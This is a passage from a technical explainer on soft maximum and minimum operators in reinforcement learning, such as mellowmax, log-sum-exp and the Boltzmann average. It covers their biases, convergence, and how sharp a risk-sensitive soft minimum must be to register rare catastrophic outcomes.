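H(w) = −Σ w_i log w_i is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are all equal, and KL is the divergence from the previous section. For positive η, log-sum-exp adds a bonus for spreading choices across actions, log-mean-exp subtracts a penalty for departing from uniform choice, and the Boltzmann average does neither. Log-sum-exp is therefore never below the largest action value, and the other two are never above it.

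### Log-sum-exp counts the actions

For n actions with uniform weights, the two logarithmic formulas differ by a constant:

L_η(x) = M_η(x) + (log n)/η

At η = 1 the constant is 4.6 for 100 actions and 1.4 for 4. A state with 100 actions worth 0 each therefore has a higher value (4.6) than a state with four actions worth 3 each (4.4). Replacing one action with ten identical copies also raises a state's value, although the agent can't do anything new.

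Sometimes the constant is harmless. If every state has the same number of actions and the process never ends, log-sum-exp adds (log n)/(η(1 − γ)) to the value of every state. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and η = 1 this is 13.9 everywhere, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. If episodes can end, though, the agent collects the bonus only while it keeps going. Suppose that there is no discounting and that the agent has four actions. One finishes the task for a reward of 0, and the other three waste a move at a cost of 1 and lead back to the same state. The best policy is to finish at once, for a value of 0. The log-sum-exp backup gives

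exp(ηV) = 1 + 3 exp(−η) exp(ηV)

which has a finite solution only if 3 exp(−η) is below 1, that is, if η is above 1.10. At η = 1 the bonus for having three ways to waste time exceeds the cost of wasting it, and repeated backups grow without limit. Mellowmax at the same η gives −1.06. The problem isn't peculiar to this example: according to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), some decision problems have a finite optimal value but no finite solution to the log-sum-exp Bellman equation when η is low enough.

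With negative η, the bonus for having more actions becomes a penalty. At η = −0.1, 100 harmless actions worth 0 give a log-sum-exp value of −46, the same as a state whose only action is worth −46. Adding another action lowers the value further, however good that action is. A designer who uses log-sum-exp as a soft minimum to flag dangerous states would therefore get an agent that avoids states with many actions.

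Log-sum-exp is also unsuitable for random outcomes, because it ignores how likely they are. Splitting "blocked aisle" into two events, "blocked by a pallet" and "blocked by a person", changes the log-sum-exp even though the warehouse is the same. Log-mean-exp with the true probabilities gives the same number either way.

### Accumulation and dilution

Mellowmax, by contrast, underestimates the largest value. If one action is worth 10 and nine are worth 0, then at η = 1 it gives 7.7, and each further action worth 0 lowers the result. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) calls this error "dilution" and the upward error of log-sum-exp "accumulation". For n actions, either error can be as large as (log n)/η in a single backup.

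Their application is the design of molecules and proteins, where an agent adds one part at a time and receives a reward only for the finished object. Errors from every step then add up. For example, suppose an agent building a protein can stop now for a reward of 20, or add ten more amino acids, with 20 choices each time, and get a reward of 0 whatever it adds. At η = 1, log-sum-exp gives continuing a value of 10 × log 20 = 30.0, so an agent that chooses in proportion to exp(value) stops only about once in 21,000 tries. Now suppose exactly one of the 20¹⁰ longer sequences is worth 30 and the rest are worth 0. Mellowmax gives continuing a value of only 0.7 at the first choice, even though the agent could reach a reward of 30.

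One remedy is to replace the uniform weights. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (Gan, Zhang and Tan, 2020) weights the actions in proportion to exp(αQ), where α is a second parameter, and then applies log-mean-exp with η. High-value actions get more weight, so low-value ones pull the result down less. Jiralerspong and colleagues raise these weights to a power q between 0 and 1. Their operator is log-sum-exp at q = 0 and soft mellowmax at q = 1, and in between it has a little of each one's error.

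The method was tested on three biological design tasks, with candidates scored by a neural network rather than in a laboratory. On the largest task, designing a fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long, the best distinct candidates averaged 2.44 at q = 0, 2.95 at q = 0.25 and 2.05 at q = 1, over 15 runs each. A standard method based on log-sum-exp with η = 1 scored 1.90. The mixture at q = 0.25 did best, but the difference between 1.90 and 2.44 is not due to q, so some of the improvement over the standard method must come from other changes, such as tuning η.

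### The Boltzmann average can move the wrong way

If one action gets better and nothing else changes, the value of a state shouldn't fall. Log-mean-exp and log-sum-exp both satisfy this condition, since their derivatives are the weights w_i, which are never negative. The derivative of the Boltzmann average is

∂B_η/∂x_i = w_i [1 + η(x_i − B_η)]

For positive η, this derivative is negative whenever x_i is more than one temperature, 1/η, below the average. Raising such a value lowers the average, because the value gains weight while it is still below the average, and this outweighs the increase in the value itself.

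With η = 1 and two actions worth 10 and x, the Boltzmann average is 9.9995 at x = 0. Raising x to 7 lowers the average to 9.86, and it keeps falling until it reaches 9.72 at x = 8.7. The gap below the maximum of 10 is small because the better action keeps most of the weight. With two actions, the gap is never more than about 0.28 times the temperature, though it can be larger with more actions.

For a soft minimum, the error is reversed, so making an action worse can raise the state's estimated value. In the blocked aisle, the robot can turn back (worth −10) or wait (worth −20). The Boltzmann average at η = −1 is −19.9995. If a second obstacle lowers the value of turning back to −17, the average rises to −19.86.

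The effect is much larger when the formula is applied to random outcomes with unequal probabilities. For the aisle's two outcomes (10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1), the Boltzmann average at η = −1 is −10.0. If the clear aisle led to a broken loading dock and was worth −7 instead of 10, the average would rise to −9.1, and a robot that used it to measure risk would prefer the warehouse with the broken dock. Log-mean-exp would correctly fall, from −7.7 to −8.1. A Boltzmann average with negative η is therefore a poor choice for risk aversion, even though it lies between the smallest value and the mean and looks like a reasonable soft minimum.

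### Why mellowmax settles on one solution

The negative derivatives also affect convergence. Asadi and Littman prove that mellowmax is a non-expansion by comparing two lists of values, x and y. Let Δ be the largest of the differences x_i − y_i. Then x_i ≤ y_i + Δ for every i, so for positive η

Σ exp(η x_i) ≤ exp(ηΔ) Σ exp(η y_i)

Dividing both sides by n, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives M_η(x) − M_η(y) ≤ Δ. Exchanging x and y gives the same bound on M_η(y) − M_η(x), so the two results differ by at most Δ, the largest difference between corresponding entries of the lists. The case of negative η follows from M_η(x) = −M_−η(−x). The proof doesn't depend on the factor 1/n, so it also covers log-sum-exp, and log-mean-exp weighted by any fixed reference distribution.

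Each discounted backup therefore brings any two guesses closer by at least a factor of γ, which is why they reach the same solution.

The Boltzmann average can increase differences. Its derivatives still sum to one, so if one of them is negative, the others sum to more than one. With the values 10 and 7 at η = 1, the derivatives are 1.09 and −0.09. Raising the 10 slightly and lowering the 7 by the same amount changes the average by 1.18 times that amount. With two actions, the factor is at most about 1.2 at any sharpness, so a discount below about 0.83 is enough to restore convergence, but most applications use a discount closer to one.

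Soft mellowmax can fail in the same way. Gan and colleagues give an example with α = η = 1 in which changing the inputs by 45 changes the result by 45.018. They prove convergence when α is at most η/(exp(cη) − 1), where c is twice the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 1, α can be at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which makes soft mellowmax practically identical to ordinary mellowmax. The proof doesn't guarantee convergence at α = 1, the value Jiralerspong and colleagues used in their main comparison.

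### Two fixed points

Littman showed in 1996 that the Boltzmann average isn't a non-expansion, but Asadi and Littman knew of no published problem in which it led to two different solutions. They constructed one with two states (one terminal), two actions, a discount of 0.98 and η = 16.55. The Boltzmann backup has two fixed points there. The initial values determine which one repeated backups reach, and some backups move the estimates away from both.

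They then ran SARSA, a learning algorithm that moves Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. If the agent uses the Boltzmann weights as its action probabilities, the average of this target contains the Boltzmann average of the next action values. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates never settled because random variation in the samples kept moving them from one fixed point to the other. Mellowmax backups with the same parameter converged quickly to a single solution.

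A problem with just one decision is enough to see how this happens. An agent can stop for a reward of 0 or continue for a reward of 0.2, after which it faces the same choice again. With a discount of 0.98, continuing forever is worth 10. At η = 1 the Boltzmann backup for continuing is

Q ← 0.2 + 0.98 × Q/(1 + exp(−Q))

The iteration converges to 0.52 when started from 0 and to 9.98 when started from 10. Starting values below 2.99 lead to the lower solution, and those above it lead to the higher one. Both solutions are self-consistent. If the agent's estimate of the value of continuing is 0.52, it stops 37% of the time, and continuing is worth 0.52 to an agent that stops that often. If the estimate is 9.98, the agent almost never stops, and the estimate is again correct.

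The instability therefore comes partly from how the agent chooses actions, not only from the formula. The Boltzmann average is the correct mean value for an agent that will keep choosing actions with Boltzmann probabilities. Mellowmax isn't the mean under its own tilted weights, so Asadi and Littman have to compute a separate policy parameter in every state. Predicting the return of an agent that keeps using Boltzmann probabilities requires the Boltzmann average, even though there may be more than one answer.

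A formula with a single solution can still be inaccurate. In the same problem, mellowmax at η = 1 settles at 0.44, further from 10 than either Boltzmann solution, because its uniform weights count stopping as half of the agent's options at every step. Log-sum-exp settles at 10.002, but the example favours it, since only one of the two actions is good and little overestimation accumulates.

The general bounds give the same impression. Gan and colleagues prove that mellowmax action values end up within

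γ log n / (η(1 − γ))

of the optimal ones. Lee and Na prove that Boltzmann Q-learning approaches a region around the optimal values whose radius is this same expression, multiplied by the ratio between the most and the least frequently updated entries of the table. For the stop-or-continue problem the expression equals 34, so the region easily contains both fixed points. With log-sum-exp or mellowmax, Lee and Na prove convergence to one solution with probability one. Their proofs assume independent samples, which an agent following one continuous stream of experience doesn't have. If all entries are updated equally often, mellowmax's advantage in these results is uniqueness, not a smaller worst-case error.

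### How often the problem occurs

Asadi and Littman also generated 200 random decision problems and ran repeated backups with each operator, for at most 1,000 iterations:

| | Did not terminate | More than one fixed point | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann average | 8 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 231.65 |
| Mellowmax | 0 | 0 | 201.32 |

Boltzmann backups terminated in 96% of the problems, which hardly suggests that the Boltzmann average is usually unstable. Still, a 4% failure rate is a good reason to prefer mellowmax in a planner that has to work unattended. The rate also depends on how the random problems were generated, and it might be higher or lower on real problems.

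Their two learning experiments are less informative about the choice of backup. In the first, a simulated taxi received a reward of 1 for delivering one passenger, 3 for two and 15 for three, with a discount of 0.99. Over 25 runs of 300,000 steps, SARSA with Boltzmann or mellowmax policies collected much more reward than SARSA with ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise picks one at random. The ε-greedy agent rarely delivered all three passengers. Mellowmax showed no clear advantage over Boltzmann, but it did no worse, so its stability didn't come with weaker exploration.

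The second experiment was a simulated lunar lander, with a reward of +100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. Mellowmax at its best setting had a higher average return than Boltzmann at its best, over 40,000 episodes and 400 runs. But this agent learned its policy directly, without Bellman backups. It used mellowmax only to convert a neural network's outputs into action probabilities, so non-expansion can't explain the result.

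### The case for the Boltzmann average

Two years later, Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, argued that the lack of a convergence guarantee matters less than it seems. They showed that repeated Boltzmann backups, even if they never settle, eventually stay at or below the optimal action values, and no further below them than

γ(n − 1)/(1 − γ) × max{ 1/(η + 2), 2Q_max/(1 + exp(η)) }

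where Q_max is the largest possible action value. So failing to converge doesn't mean that the values diverge. The bound is loose, however. In the stop-or-continue problem it allows an error of 264 when the true value is only 10.

They also prove that the Boltzmann average's error shrinks exponentially as η grows, while mellowmax's shrinks only in proportion to 1/η. For the values 0, 6 and 9 at η = 10, mellowmax is 0.11 below the maximum and the Boltzmann average less than a trillionth below. This advantage depends on one action being clearly best. If the gap between the best two actions is about one temperature, the Boltzmann error is also proportional to 1/η, which is why the explicit bound contains the term 1/(η + 2).

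The more influential part of the argument was empirical. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates action values and learns by Q-learning. It computes its training targets with a "target network", an older copy of itself that stays fixed between occasional updates. Song and colleagues replaced the maximum in those targets with a Boltzmann average or with mellowmax. They left the ε-greedy exploration unchanged, so any difference in scores comes from the backup. Average scores on six Atari games, over five runs each, were:

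| Game | Maximum | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Both soft operators scored higher than the maximum on every game. Each did better than the other on three of the six games, mostly by margins that are small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison with the maximum slightly favors the soft operators, because Song and colleagues tried η = 1, 5 and 10 and reported the best score, while the maximum has no parameter to tune.

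The very large gain on Asterix is mainly due to the baseline's poor performance. Double DQN, an older fix that chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another, already scored 5,524 there. A soft target can also do serious damage if η is too low. Adding a Boltzmann target to double DQN lowered the Asterix score to 3,477 at η = 1, but raised it to 10,266 at η = 5 and 6,588 at η = 10. On Seaquest, the same change lowered the score from 5,695 to 272 at η = 1 and raised it to 6,254 at η = 10.

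Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller upward bias from noisy action values, and mellowmax also reduces this bias. If they are right, the experiment supports softening the maximum but is weak evidence for any particular formula. The experiment dates from 2019 and uses baselines from 2015 and 2016, so the gains may differ in size for newer agents.

### Later tests

Gan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 on four small games, again with five runs each. The Boltzmann average scored slightly higher than mellowmax on all four (for example, 56.4 against 55.5 on Catcher and 29.8 against 28.2 on a simplified Asterix), but the differences were within the variation between runs. Both beat plain DQN and double DQN on three games, while on the fourth, Pixelcopter, mellowmax and double DQN were practically tied. Soft mellowmax had the highest average on every game, but Gan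 and colleagues invented it, and it has an extra parameter to tune.

*DeepMellow* (Kim, Asadi and colleagues) tests whether mellowmax makes learning stable enough to do without a target network. In Seaquest, the mellowmax agent without a target network scored 1,205 after 8 million steps, compared with 962 for a DQN with one. In Breakout, it scored 38 after 10 million steps, compared with 26 for the DQN. The best η was 1 in two simple control tasks, 30 in Seaquest and 1,000 in Breakout. Raising η from 30 to 40 in Seaquest reduced the area under the learning curve by more than two thirds. At η = 1,000, mellowmax over four actions is at most 0.0014 below the maximum, so the best setting in Breakout was almost an ordinary maximum unless the differences between action values were also tiny. The tests didn't include a Boltzmann agent, so they don't show which formula is better.

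In both direct comparisons, the choice of η affected deep Q-networks far more than the choice between mellowmax and the Boltzmann average, which made little measurable difference. For risk aversion and soft minima, there are much clearer mathematical reasons to choose one formula over another.

| Use | Suitable formula | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion over random outcomes | Log-mean-exp with the environment's probabilities | Log-sum-exp ignores probabilities, and the Boltzmann average can rise when an outcome gets worse |
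| Soft minimum over actions | Log-mean-exp, with uniform or policy weights | Log-sum-exp penalises having more actions, and the Boltzmann average isn't monotone |
| Soft maximum in a planner that must converge | Mellowmax | One solution, and no bonus for extra actions |
| Rewarding varied behaviour | Log-sum-exp | The entropy bonus is intended, but action counts and episode lengths need checking |
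| Predicting the average return of an agent that chooses with Boltzmann weights | Boltzmann average | It is the agent's true mean value, though there may be several solutions |
| Targets for a deep Q-network | Boltzmann average or mellowmax | Tests don't separate them, and both need tuning |
| Searching a very large tree of designs | A mixture of log-sum-exp and soft mellowmax | It limits both accumulation and dilution |

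## How sharp the soft minimum must be to register a rare catastrophic action

Log-mean-exp with a negative η makes an agent cautious only if the sharpness |η| is high enough. Otherwise, a rare catastrophic action barely changes the value of a state, and the agent acts almost as if it used the mean.

### A catastrophe with probability 0.01

Suppose a policy takes an action worth −100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise takes actions worth 10. With the policy's own probabilities as the reference distribution, the soft minimum is

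M_η = 10 − (1/|η|) log(0.99 + 0.01 exp(110|η|))

where 110 is the gap between the usual value and the catastrophic one. The example is invented and its results are plain arithmetic. The same arithmetic applies to a random outcome with a 1% chance of disaster.

| Sharpness | Soft minimum | Tilted weight of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 2.9% |
| 0.024 | 4.9 | 12% |
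| 0.042 | −6.4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −54 | 99.8% |
| 1 | −95 | 100% |

(The entry for 0.042 uses the unrounded sharpness, 0.0418.)

The catastrophe carries half the tilted weight when the two terms inside the logarithm are equal. For a catastrophe with probability p and a gap D, this means p exp(|η|D) = 1 − p, or

|η| = log((1 − p)/p) / D

In the example this is log(99)/110 = 0.0418.

The required sharpness depends only weakly on how rare the catastrophe is. It is 0.0418 for a probability of one in a hundred and 0.126 for one in a million, so it only triples when the event becomes ten thousand times rarer. But a sharpness chosen for the more common event is almost useless for the rarer one. At 0.0418, a one-in-a-million chance of −100 lowers the soft minimum by only 0.002. The size of the loss matters much more than its probability, because the required sharpness is inversely proportional to the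 gap between the catastrophic value and the ordinary one.

The soft minimum can be far above the catastrophe's value even when most of the weight is on the catastrophe. At a sharpness of 0.1, the catastrophe has 99.8% of the weight, but the soft minimum is still 46 above the catastrophe's value of −100. This gap is about log(1/p)/|η|, so reducing it to 5 takes a sharpness of 0.92. For most purposes that much sharpness is unnecessary, since the agent only has to rank its options correctly.

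### When the decision changes

Suppose the agent can also choose a state where every action is worth 5. It prefers that state once the other state's soft minimum falls below 5, which happens at a sharpness of about 0.024, when the catastrophe has only 12% of the weight. The half-weight formula is therefore useful for estimating the scale of the sharpness required, but the value for a particular decision also depends on the alternative.

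One can turn the question around and ask how likely the catastrophe must be before the agent gives up the chance of 10 for a sure 5. Setting the soft minimum equal to 5 and solving for p gives

p = (exp(5|η|) − 1) / (exp(110|η|) − 1)

A risk-neutral agent accepts a probability of up to 4.5% for the catastrophic action. With a soft minimum, the limit falls to 2.6% at a sharpness of 0.01, 0.24% at 0.042 and about one in 92,000 at 0.1. At a sharpness of 1 it is below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the agent refuses at any probability that could matter in practice. This may be too cautious even if every value and probability is known exactly.

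When the designer knows the range of possible returns but not their probabilities, a result from Marthe and colleagues is useful. If the best action's mean is Δ higher than the next best, and all returns lie within a range of width R, the best action stays the same for any sharpness below 8Δ/R². The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, which implies that the soft minimum is at most |η|R²/8 below the mean. In the example, Δ is 3.9 and R is 110, so no sharpness below 0.0026 can change the decision. The decision actually changes at a sharpness nine times higher, because the bound must also hold for distributions with a much larger variance.

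When a gamble is compared with a sure alternative, the agent switches at most once as the sharpness rises, because the gamble's soft minimum only falls. With two risky options, it can switch back. Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 but has a 1% chance of −50, and option B gives 5 but has a one-in-a-million chance of −100. The agent prefers A below a sharpness of about 0.06, B between 0.06 and 0.18, and A again above 0.18. In the middle range, it gives the 1% risk substantial weight but still nearly ignores the one-in-a-million risk. At higher sharpness, each option's soft minimum depends mainly on its possible loss, so the agent prefers A, whose loss is smaller.

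Marthe and colleagues describe the same structure for whole policies. In a finite problem with a fixed number of steps, only finitely many policies are ever optimal as η varies, and each is optimal on a finite union of intervals. In their example, an agent has to reach a goal quickly without falling off a cliff, and each of its moves has a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. The best route changes only at a series of breakpoints in η, so raising the sharpness between breakpoints has no effect on behaviour.

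### An adversary who pays

The optimisation form of log-mean-exp from the section on what to average over helps to explain these thresholds. For negative η,

M_η(x) = min over q of [ Σ q_i x_i + KL(q‖p)/|η| ]

where q is any alternative distribution over the same values. The proof is short. Solving the definition of the tilted weights w for x_i gives x_i = M_η + (1/|η|) log(p_i/w_i). Substituting this into the bracket turns it into

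M_η + KL(q‖w)/|η|

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is M_η, attained at q = w.

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, interpret the minimisation as a game. The policy's adversary is the imaginary opponent described earlier, and the KL term is what this adversary pays to make bad trajectories likelier. In the example the adversary's best choices are:

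| Sharpness | Probability of the catastrophe | Mean at that probability | Payment | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9% | 6.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.042 | 50% | −45 | 38.6 | −6.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | −99.8 | 45.9 | −54 |
| 1 | 100% | −100 | 4.6 | −95 |

Making the catastrophe certain takes log(1/p) = 4.6 units of divergence. At a sharpness of 0.01, the penalty for this divergence is 460, far more than the 110 or so by which the adversary could lower the mean, so it changes the probabilities only slightly. At a sharpness of 0.1, the penalty is 46, and the change is well worth making. The penalty and the reduction in the mean are about equal when |η| is log(1/p)/D, or 0.042, which is why the half-weight formula has this form. The formula contains the logarithm of p because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the factor by which the adversary changes the probability.

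The adversary can't add outcomes to which the reference distribution p gives zero probability, because any q that includes them has infinite divergence from p. The soft minimum therefore won't register a catastrophe that p leaves out, however sharp it is. This is a practical problem when a designer estimates p from data that happen to contain no catastrophes.

The tilted probabilities can also represent an agent's beliefs. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes an observer whose probabilities are distorted by the gains and losses at stake. If the same formula describes an agent's own choices, then in the limit of infinite sharpness the agent is "anti-rational" and always picks the worst action. A soft minimum over actions therefore doesn't predict what a competent agent will do.

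Positive η also has an adversarial interpretation, but this adversary changes payoffs, while the one described above changes only probabilities. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014), the agent first chooses its action probabilities. The adversary then subtracts an amount from each action's payoff and incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with that amount. It subtracts most from the actions whose probabilities the agent has raised most relative to the reference distribution. At the solution, every action has the same payoff after the subtraction, so the agent protects itself by randomising. This is a reason for varied behaviour under a soft maximum.

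### Where mean and variance mislead

The variance in the example is 119.8, so the mean–variance approximation from the first section is 8.9 − 59.9|η|. At a sharpness of 0.01, the approximation is reasonable, giving 8.3 when the true value is 8.0. At 0.042 it gives 6.4 when the true value is −6.4, and at 0.1 it gives 2.9 when the true value is −54. A designer who relied on it would expect the agent to choose the guaranteed 5 only at a sharpness above 0.065, nearly three times the real threshold.

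As Noorani and colleagues note, the exact objective includes all the higher moments of the return. The next term in the expansion is η²/6 times the third central moment, which is large and negative when there is a small chance of a big loss. For two outcomes, the ratio of this term to the variance term is

|η| D (1 − 2p) / 3

in absolute value. In the example it is 0.36 at a sharpness of 0.01 and 3.6 at 0.1. The approximation is therefore safe only while the gap is small compared with about three temperatures. Adding more terms helps up to a point, but above a sharpness of about 0.051 the series no longer converges.

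The mean and variance also don't show whether a rare outcome is a catastrophe or a jackpot. A gamble that pays 7.8 with probability 0.99 and 117.8 with probability 0.01 has the same mean and variance as the original example, so the approximation gives both a value of 2.9 at a sharpness of 0.1. The true soft minimum is 7.9 for this gamble and −54 for the original.

### Limits on the probability of a bad return

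The entropic objective also limits how likely bad returns can be. If X is the return and T is some threshold, exp(−|η|X) is at least exp(−|η|T) whenever X is at or below T. Its expectation is therefore at least exp(−|η|T) times the probability of such a return. By definition, the expectation is also exp(−|η|M_η). Combining the two gives

P(X ≤ T) ≤ exp(−|η|(M_η − T))

This is Chernoff's bound, which Marthe and colleagues use to relate the entropic measure to the probability of falling below a threshold T. The bound shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time T moves further below the soft minimum by an amount equal to the temperature.

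Now suppose all we know about a policy is that its soft minimum is at least 5. At a sharpness of 0.1, its probability of a return of −100 or worse is at most one in 36,000. At a sharpness of 0.01 the same value guarantees only that the probability is below 35%. To conclude from a soft minimum of c that the chance of a return at or below T is at most δ, the designer needs

|η| ≥ log(1/δ) / (c − T)

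For c = 5, T = −100 and δ = 1%, the sharpness must be at least 0.044. This lower limit is close to the half-weight threshold, but it can be calculated without knowing the return distribution. If T is the worst possible return, the bound equals the true probability of T divided by its tilted weight. When the tilted weight is one half, the bound is therefore twice the true probability, or 2% in the example. At a sharpness of 0.01, the bound is 34%.

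The bound can be very loose for milder thresholds. In the example, the probability of a negative return is 1%, but the tightest bound, reached at a sharpness of 0.021, is 88%. The bound is this loose because it must allow for slightly negative returns, which would hardly affect the soft minimum, even though the example has none. Marthe and colleagues expect better approximations for returns with light tails, which in decision problems means frequent and varied rewards.

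They also show that for this purpose there is a point beyond which more sharpness is useless. If every policy has at least a probability p of returning a or less, where a is negative, then the bound on a negative return exceeds 1 once |η| passes log(1/p)/|a|. In the example this happens at 0.046. (The printed proof has some sign errors, but the argument works.)

All of this assumes that the agent faces the environment for which the designer computed the soft minimum. Noorani and colleagues give a bound that allows for a changed environment. Suppose returns never exceed R_max, and the change moves the distribution of trajectories by a KL divergence of at most ε. By the dual form, the mean return can't fall below M_η − ε/|η|, and therefore

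P(X ≤ T) ≤ (R_max − M_η + ε/|η|) / (R_max − T)

The result is stated for the optimal policy, but the proof works for any policy. At a sharpness of 0.0237, where the soft minimum is 5, allowing a divergence of up to 0.196 bounds the probability of the catastrophe at 12%. The adversary would choose this same probability, so the bound can't be improved in this case. But the bound falls only linearly as the soft minimum rises, and higher sharpness doesn't always tighten it. With no change in the environment and a sharpness of 0.1, the bound is 58% for an event whose true probability is 1%. How large a divergence to allow is a separate choice, and is part of setting the parameter from a tolerance for risk.

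### When the size of the worst loss is unknown

The thresholds so far depend on the gap D, but a designer may not know how bad the worst action is. At low sharpness, a mistake about the loss has a limited effect on the soft minimum, but once the catastrophic action dominates, the soft minimum changes by almost as much as that action's value. If the action is really worth −200 instead of −100, the mean falls by 1, while the soft minimum falls by 4.9 at a sharpness of 0.01 and by 100 at a sharpness of 0.1. A designer who underestimates the loss therefore gets a more cautious agent than planned, provided that the agent's action values eventually reflect the true loss, while one who overestimates it may set the sharpness too low.

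This strong response to size is partly an advantage. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) proves that the entropic measure is "sensitive to large losses", meaning that any gamble with some chance of a loss becomes unacceptable if its stakes are raised far enough. At a sharpness of 0.01 the example has a value of 8.0, but multiplying all its values by 3.4 makes the soft minimum slightly negative. Such scaling never changes the sign of the mean or of CVaR. The average of the worst 20% of outcomes is 4.5, so an agent using CVaR at that level would prefer the gamble to nothing even if all the values were scaled up until the possible loss was a billion. Some authors count the entropic measure's dependence on reward scale as a defect, but this dependence is why an agent using the measure rejects the gamble when the stakes are high enough.

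If losses have no upper limit, the soft minimum can be minus infinity. Suppose the probability of a loss larger than x shrinks like exp(−cx). The exponential inside the formula grows like exp(|η|x), so its expectation is finite only if the sharpness |η| is below c. The soft minimum is finite at every sharpness for a Gaussian distribution, whose tails shrink faster than any exponential, but it is minus infinity at every sharpness above zero for a power law, whose tails shrink more slowly.

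The entropic value of a loss may stay moderate until the sharpness is very close to its critical value. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, consider an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with shape 10, scale 0.24 and mean 2.4. The lowest premium the insurer will accept is the entropic value of the loss, which is finite only for a sharpness below 1/0.24 = 4.17. By their formula, the premium is 3.3 at a sharpness of 2, 8.0 at 4 and 15.5 at 4.16. A sample of past losses wouldn't reveal that the premium becomes infinite at the critical sharpness, because any finite sample gives a finite estimate.

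Sadana and colleagues also consider an insurer who doesn't trust the estimated distribution and prepares for every distribution within some distance of it. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. With most versions of it, the worst case is infinite at every positive sharpness if losses are unbounded, because an adversary can move a tiny amount of probability to an enormous loss. The Wasserstein distance grows like a power of how far that probability moves, while the entropic measure grows exponentially. They therefore use a version that limits how far any probability can move, which keeps the worst case finite.

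In sequential problems, unbounded losses can arise even if every reward is bounded, because the agent may keep losing for an unlimited time. This is why the process with random termination in the earlier section had a value of minus infinity below η ≈ −0.105. Su and colleagues derive the limit for a process that continues with probability ε at each step (here ε is not a divergence) and pays a negative reward r each time. An extra step multiplies the probability by ε and the exponential by exp(|η||r|), so the sum converges only if

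|η| < log(1/ε) / |r|

For problems with many states, each stationary policy has a matrix whose entries are its transition probabilities, each multiplied by exp(−|η|r), where r is the reward for that transition. The policy's value is finite only if the matrix's largest absolute eigenvalue is below 1.

A single trap can determine this limit for the whole problem. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap where, at each step, it loses 1 and has a 1% chance of escaping. The trap lowers the robot's mean return by 0.0001. It lowers the entropic value by 0.02 at a sharpness of 0.01, but at 0.0101 the entropic value becomes minus infinity.

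Discounting removes the infinity if rewards are bounded, because the total loss is then bounded too. A time limit also removes it, but above the critical sharpness the result depends mostly on the limit the designer chose. At a sharpness of 0.02, the trap lowers the robot's value by about 4,300 if episodes allow at most 10,000 steps in the trap, and by about 9,300 if they allow 20,000.

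## How noise limits the sharpness

A learning agent has to estimate both the values in the formula and their probabilities. A sharp soft minimum depends mostly on a few extreme values, and the agent's estimates of these are often the least accurate. Errors in the estimated values make the soft minimum too low on average, because a high sharpness gives the most weight to the values that are most underestimated. Having too few samples makes it too high, because the worst outcomes may be missing. Both problems get worse as the sharpness increases, which limits how high it can be set.

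### Errors in the estimated values

Suppose a state has n actions that are all worth v, and the agent's estimate of each one has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The exact soft minimum is v at any sharpness. For a Gaussian error e, the average of exp(−|η|e) is exp(η²σ²/2). If n is large, the average over the actions is close to this figure, and with uniform weights

M_η ≈ v − |η|σ²/2

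The errors therefore lower the soft minimum by an amount proportional to the sharpness, even though they are zero on average.

This formula fails at high sharpness. Exponential tilting moves the centre of the error distribution from 0 to −|η|σ², so errors of about that size contribute most to the average. But the most negative of n Gaussian errors is only about −σ√(2 log n). Once |η| passes

√(2 log n) / σ

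the errors that should dominate the average no longer occur among the n estimates. The lowest estimate then carries most of the weight, and the soft minimum approaches the hard minimum, which depends on the single worst error.

As an example (the figures are plain arithmetic), take σ = 5 and compare a state with 100 actions worth 10 to a state with four actions worth 8. The averages over many sets of errors are:

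| Sharpness | 100 actions worth 10 | 4 actions worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| infinite (hard minimum) | −2.5 | 2.9 |

The hard minimum ranks the states in the wrong order, because the worst of 100 errors is usually much larger than the worst of four. A soft minimum with a sharpness of 0.1 ranks them correctly. At a sharpness of roughly 0.4, both states have a value of a little over 5, so the ranking fails well below the threshold of 0.61 that the formula gives for 100 actions.

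A sharpness of 0.1 gives the correct order on average, but with a single set of estimates it gives the wrong order about 27% of the time, compared with about 90% for the hard minimum. Most of the errors at 0.1 come from having only four estimates for the second state, since the plain mean is also wrong about 22% of the time.

The bias is harmless if it shifts every state's value equally, but it matters when states differ in their number of actions or in how well the agent knows them. At a sharpness of 0.1, the bias lowers the value of a state with many actions by 0.05 if the errors have size 1, and by 5 if they have size 10. The agent then avoids the state with larger errors because it has little experience there, rather than because the environment is dangerous. Some designers want this kind of caution, but it is better to add it deliberately than to get it as a side effect of η.

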